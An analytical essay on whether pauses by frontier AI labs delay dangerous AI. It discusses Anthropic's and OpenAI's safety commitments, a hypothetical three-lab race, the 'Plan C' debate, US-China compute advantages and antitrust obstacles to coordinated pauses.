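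Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the company writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to try to follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Time magazine reported in February that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, which might not require any delay. In an April clarification, Anthropic (2026) added that it was still free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

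Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This claim is about both speed and standards. In the three-lab example, B does set the pace once A halts, but the capability still arrives later. Anthropic could be right that B would take fewer precautions than A. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

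Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, Anthropic had a second reason to change its rules. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. But a promise to delay only when in the lead creates a similar incentive not to admit being in the lead. The promise may also rarely apply in a close race. Anthropic was the sole record holder on Epoch's index for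 at most 17 days in November 2026, and its leaders could reasonably have doubted that this was a lead.

OpenAI's equivalent rulebook is its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

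The provision makes sense if a safeguard protects few people once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. It also lets a lab that is months behind influence the leader, whose safeguards could weaken if that lab releases a reckless model and could stay in place if it withholds the model. This kind of restraint is unrelated to how soon a capability first arrives.

OpenAI's 2018 charter requires more of a trailing lab. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI said it worried that a race in the last stage of development would leave no time for adequate precautions.

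In the three-lab example, B would stop and help A. A would no longer have a rival four months behind, so it could slow down, but with B's researchers and perhaps B's chips, it could also finish before month 12. The charter therefore mainly lets a careful leader work without pressure, and it delays AI only if that leader chooses to take longer.

A close race can keep both Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's from taking effect. If two labs are nearly level, each can say that it isn't far enough ahead to delay, and that the other isn't close enough to AGI, or careful enough, to deserve help.

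### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic made its best-known statement about a pause by a single lab in a June 2026 essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. It wrote that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). The company also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The Irish Times reported that warning prominently in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

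Anthropic also said in the essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what starts and ends a pause.

Neither of Anthropic's objections is about dates. Anthropic may think, reasonably, that a few extra months would be worth little without the deliberation, but that is different from thinking there would be no extra months.

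In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Appealing to the government rather than to their own managers makes sense if competition makes each company hurry, because a common rule would slow every company without changing which one was ahead.

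By September, Anthropic's chief executive also wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with the models. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had taken a small step by itself. It had delayed a pretraining run and promised to try a 14-day waiting period before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

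Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of these steps with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. For the pretraining run, which started six weeks late while other research continued, the model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

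The gap between six weeks and two or three days shows that the length of a pause can be a misleading measure of restraint. A lab that delays pretraining can still test ideas and improve the models it already has. Even these small delays hold back worldwide progress by the full amount only if no other lab is about to reach the same point first.

### Asking one leading lab to stop

Some people who want AI to slow down still don't want the most careful lab to stop first. They argue that the lab would delay dangerous AI slightly and then lose its influence. Less careful companies would build the systems that matter most, and the lab that had stopped could no longer slow down later, when a few months of delay might be much more valuable.

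Alexander (2026) develops this into a strategy in *Against SURA*. His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that might last decades. Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on one. Companies that take the danger seriously would get as far ahead as they could, then agree to pause just before reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The pause would last as long as their joint lead over the next company, and they would spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. They would then release a system they hoped was safe, just before their rivals finished a dangerous one.

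Plan C therefore includes a pause by the leaders, but at the end of the race. Alexander wants it then because researchers could study systems that were almost superintelligent. Alexander thinks that asking careful companies to stop now would give up that chance and do little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

The three-lab example shows that this plan depends on how much B learns from A's work. If A, the careful lab in this case, halts at the start, B finishes in month 22. If A works until month 12, stops just before finishing and keeps its findings secret from B, B still finishes in month 22, and A has ten months to study very advanced systems. Plan C is then better than an early halt, as long as A's own systems stay under control. But if B learns as much from A's nearly finished work as it would have from A's success, B finishes in month 16. A then gets four months of study,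 and the world gets dangerous AI six months sooner than if A had never started.

So the delay under Plan C depends on secrecy. A leader that sells its models to pay for research, publishes their scores and loses staff to rivals will struggle to keep those six months. It also has to maintain secrecy throughout the race.

Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a lone pause. Irving favours a conditional pause, which doesn't give up Plan C because the lab can resume if nobody follows. A lab pausing alone can also name the teams and projects that will stop, whereas an agreement between companies needs a definition of capability research that fits all of them. Irving would let the definition of the pause change as other companies and countries joined.

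Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than an unconditional one. To keep a promise like "we will stop if they do", managers must judge whether rivals are really stopping, using ambiguous evidence that the rivals may be trying to shape. Companies rarely act on such evidence. An unconditional decision to stop for three months is easier to carry out.

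A lab with a lead of several months can try a pause without falling behind, but if two labs are level, the one that pauses will probably fall behind for a while. If labs normally keep a new model secret for several months, a three-month pause could end before anyone knows whether it worked.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that many of the ways things could go well involve no global pause, so the plan for that case matters. But Mowshowitz expects that reasonable calls for labs to stop would help even without a global pause. Alexander evaluates a world in which every careful lab has obeyed the call, whereas in practice the call might lead a few engineers to resign and make a few managers more cautious. Mowshowitz concedes that extreme calls could still do harm and that the direction of the effect is unclear.

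A lab that stopped would also give up a lot of money, which could make its warnings more convincing. When a company says AI might kill everyone but keeps building it, many listeners conclude that the company doesn't mean what it says. Lifland makes the same argument about countries, and wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious. No one knows how large this effect would be, because no lab has ever shut down a successful business for this reason.

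Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it amounts in practice to American nationalists' argument that they should win the race because they are the good guys. He argues that a rule of conduct should make the world better if everyone followed it, and that this one would not, because most people in a conflict believe they are the good side.

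That moral objection also affects timing. If OpenAI, Anthropic and a Chinese lab each believe that they are the careful one, each will try to build a lead to use later. All of them will then speed up, and the lead that would have allowed the final pause may never appear. Plan C works best if one group of labs is clearly more careful than the rest and far ahead of them, but only the size of the lead is easy to check.

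*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander compares a lone halt to giving up nuclear weapons while enemies keep theirs, or to Ukraine surrendering because war is evil. Pace instead compares joining the race to forming a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and then to restore democracy. Pace also compares it to a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

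The two sets of analogies differ in where the danger comes from. A Ukrainian army protects Ukraine from the other army, but a second doomsday device protects nobody from the first unless its builders can make theirs safe. The choice between the analogies therefore depends on how likely a careful lab is to make its AI safe, and neither Alexander nor Pace can establish that by analogy.

### Delay against a worse winner

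Most of these arguments are about which lab would end up in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the general case for caring about that, arguing that the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This is compatible with the claim that a leader's halt delays AI, but someone who accepts both claims has to weigh one against the other.

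The imaginary Anthropic employee in the LessWrong thread put the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic built AGI and 30% if another company did. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It thinks the United States could delay for about a year without losing that lead. As a rough calculation, if a year's delay cut the other company's 30% in the same proportion, the risk would fall to 16%, almost the same as the 15% for Anthropic.

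The 15% and 16% are close only by coincidence, and comparing them makes the halt look better than it should. The Project assumes in its 40% figure that labs use the extra time for safety work under outside supervision, and a company that had just overtaken Anthropic might use it to build more capable models instead. But the 15% and 30% are also only illustrative. Even a few months' delay could be worth more than keeping the leader in front if rivals are nearly as careful as the leader, while a year might not be enough if they are much more reckless.

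Employees of the leading lab weigh the same considerations differently from everybody else. People tend to overestimate how careful their own company is. If the staff of most labs believe their own lab is the safest, most of them are wrong, and they will all reject a halt for the same reason.

### Whether an American slowdown slows China

The most common objection to slowing the leading American labs is that China would win. The AI Futures Project replies that China would slow down too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer new algorithms and models to steal. They would not stop, because they also do their own research. Estimates of the share of their progress that comes from borrowing range from about half to four-fifths, the figure in Gan's calibration.

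The Project gives three other reasons for slowing down at home. China might choose to follow, because its government also wants to avoid an accident. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before China overtook it. And American labs cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so if they raced to a superhuman system, China might steal it almost at once. If they slowed down and used the time to improve security, they could end up with a longer lead where it mattered most.

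The slowdown in China is an argument for restraint by all the leading American labs together, but only a weak one for restraint by a single leader. If only one lab stopped, Chinese companies could distill another's models, as they could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

Whose restraint matters more also depends on timing. The Project accepts that an early slowdown might use up some of the lead America would want later. A Chinese lab could catch up with today's models while American labs waited, and then be close behind for the most dangerous part of the race. The Project's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but all are confident that labs should do so once AI can do the work of a company's software engineers.

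Parrack argues that America has room to slow down because its real advantage is in computing power. A leading American lab with 3.5 times a Chinese lab's computing power could match the Chinese lab's research using about 29% of that power, if their models were equally good. It could use the rest for safety work and customers. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States, with nine times as much in total, put in the same amount, America would have 17 times as much as China left for running AI systems, including ones that defend against attacks.

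Parrack considers three ways in which the advantage could fail. China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. If three equal Chinese labs merged their research, an American lab would need 86% of its computing power to match them, up from 29%, and would have little to spare. The same would happen if smuggling or new factories tripled the chips at one Chinese lab.

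An accidental loss of the lead is harder to guard against. The United States can speed up in time only if it notices that China is close, and American officials mostly judge Chinese labs by the models they release. A Chinese lab that kept its best system private could overtake American labs unnoticed. An American lab that had moved its people and chips to other work would also need time to return to full speed.

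Parrack argues that racing may be no faster than a steadier pace, because OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release. If that is right, a steadier pace would not set America back, but it would not delay dangerous capabilities either, though it might make them safer. People who want delay should therefore be careful with this argument.

The American advantage over China also does not measure a leading company's advantage over its American rivals. Anthropic, for example, does not have nine times OpenAI's computing power. The United States may therefore be able to keep its lead through a slowdown that would cause any single American company to lose its own.

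### Four possible targets

A campaigner, a government or a worried employee could try to persuade the leader, the leading group, the runner-up or labs further back. The table applies the three-lab example to each of these choices. In the middle column, A works at full speed unless it is the lab that halts. In the last column, A follows something like Plan C: it stops just short of finishing in month 12, keeps its results secret and waits until the next lab is about to finish. The example assumes that B would finish in month 22 without A's help and that C, working alone, would finish in month 24.

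| Who halts | First arrival if A races | First arrival if A waits on the brink |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 22 |
| A, the leader | Month 22 | A has already halted |
| A and B, the leading group | Month 24 | A has already halted |
| B, the runner-up | Month 12, or somewhat later if A relaxes | Month 24 |
| C, further back | Month 12 | Month 22 |
| B and C | Month 12, or somewhat later if A relaxes | Whenever A chooses |

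If the leading lab is racing, its own restraint matters far more than any other lab's, and a trailing lab's restraint matters very little. But if the leader intends to wait as long as it can, the next lab's progress determines how long that is. Each month of delay at the next lab then lets the leader wait another month, so a trailing lab's restraint can matter a lot.

The leader is the obvious lab to ask for restraint if it really is ahead. In the example, its decision alone delays the capability by up to ten months. But outsiders have to know which lab is ahead. In late 2026 the top labs were level on general tests and led on different tasks, so a campaigner might have picked the wrong one. A halt by the leader also does the most to change which lab wins, though this matters less if the runner-up is about as careful.

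**The leading group** looks only slightly better than A in the table, adding two months to A's ten, because C needs no help from the others. If C learned as much from A and B as Chinese labs seem to learn from American ones, a halt by the group would slow C much more and could gain years. A joint halt also keeps the careful labs in the same order, which answers much of the worry that a worse lab would win, but labs outside the group gain on all of them. Some people therefore oppose a joint halt now and would save it for the last stage, because they fear the group would otherwise use up its lead before then.

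A government could restrain all the labs without determining which one was ahead. The AI Futures Project suggests that each American company should use at least 70% of its computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Another option is to let companies use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research. Because such rules would apply to both the leader and the runner-up, neither would have to trust the other to hold back.

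Restraint by the runner-up can make a racing leader relax, though judging by the models of race pressure, this usually gains less than the leader's own restraint. It can also give a leader that wants to spend its lead on safety more time to wait. If A's work leaks, B would finish in month 16, and A could wait only four months. If B dropped out, A could wait until month 24, even if all its secrets had reached B. The best time to ask the runner-up for restraint is therefore after the leader has made a believable promise to wait.

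Restraint by labs further back does no good while two faster labs are still running, unless the slower labs become safer themselves or keep dangerous models out of public hands. A lab that gives up may even speed up the leaders if it leases them its chips, as xAI did. Restraint by trailing labs starts to affect when advanced AI arrives once every lab ahead of them has stopped, and in a long pause theirs is the only restraint that matters.

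### When a trailing lab can block a pause

A trailing lab's restraint can also matter if a leading lab makes its own restraint conditional on it. Anthropic's June offer to pause depended on other developers "at or near the frontier" also pausing. If Anthropic means it, a lab that could not delay anything by stopping alone could still determine whether a delay of ten months or more takes place.

A condition that every lab must agree becomes harder to meet as the number of labs grows. If five labs each had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, all five would agree about a third of the time. In practice their decisions would be linked. A lab would have more reason to join if its strongest rivals signed, partly because refusing would attract attention.

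A leader that plans to pause, however, needs agreement only from labs that could catch up before the pause ends. If it stops for three months, it doesn't need the consent of a lab that would take eight months to draw level. In late 2026, a short pause at Anthropic would have required agreement from OpenAI and Google, and perhaps Meta and xAI, but probably not from any Chinese lab. A company that refuses to stop for three months because a Chinese lab hasn't agreed is therefore asking for more than it needs. A pause of several years would have required China's agreement as well.

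Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This objection is strong against an American pause of many years, but much weaker against one that ends before China could catch up.

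American labs that agreed among themselves to hold back might also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most such agreements, but condemn a few kinds without hearing a justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead, who studies antitrust law, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

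Safety might not be a defence. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

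The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal problem if each lab decides for itself under public pressure. The scheme is harder to defend if each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal agreement is riskiest. Notification, checks and penalties would make the other labs trust a pause, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

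Alexander's joint pause among careful companies is therefore legally difficult, and Irving's lone pause is much safer. A lone pause could still cause legal trouble if the company publicly invited rivals to match it, since the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against firms for inviting a competitor to collude even when the competitor never replied. It would be safer for a lab to announce its own decision without inviting others to follow, but it would then learn the least about whether they intended to.

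Congress could solve the problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reach certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest answer and the least likely one in the near term. A law would also keep any one American lab from blocking a pause by refusing to join. It would not bind Chinese labs, so American labs could safely wait only until those labs caught up.
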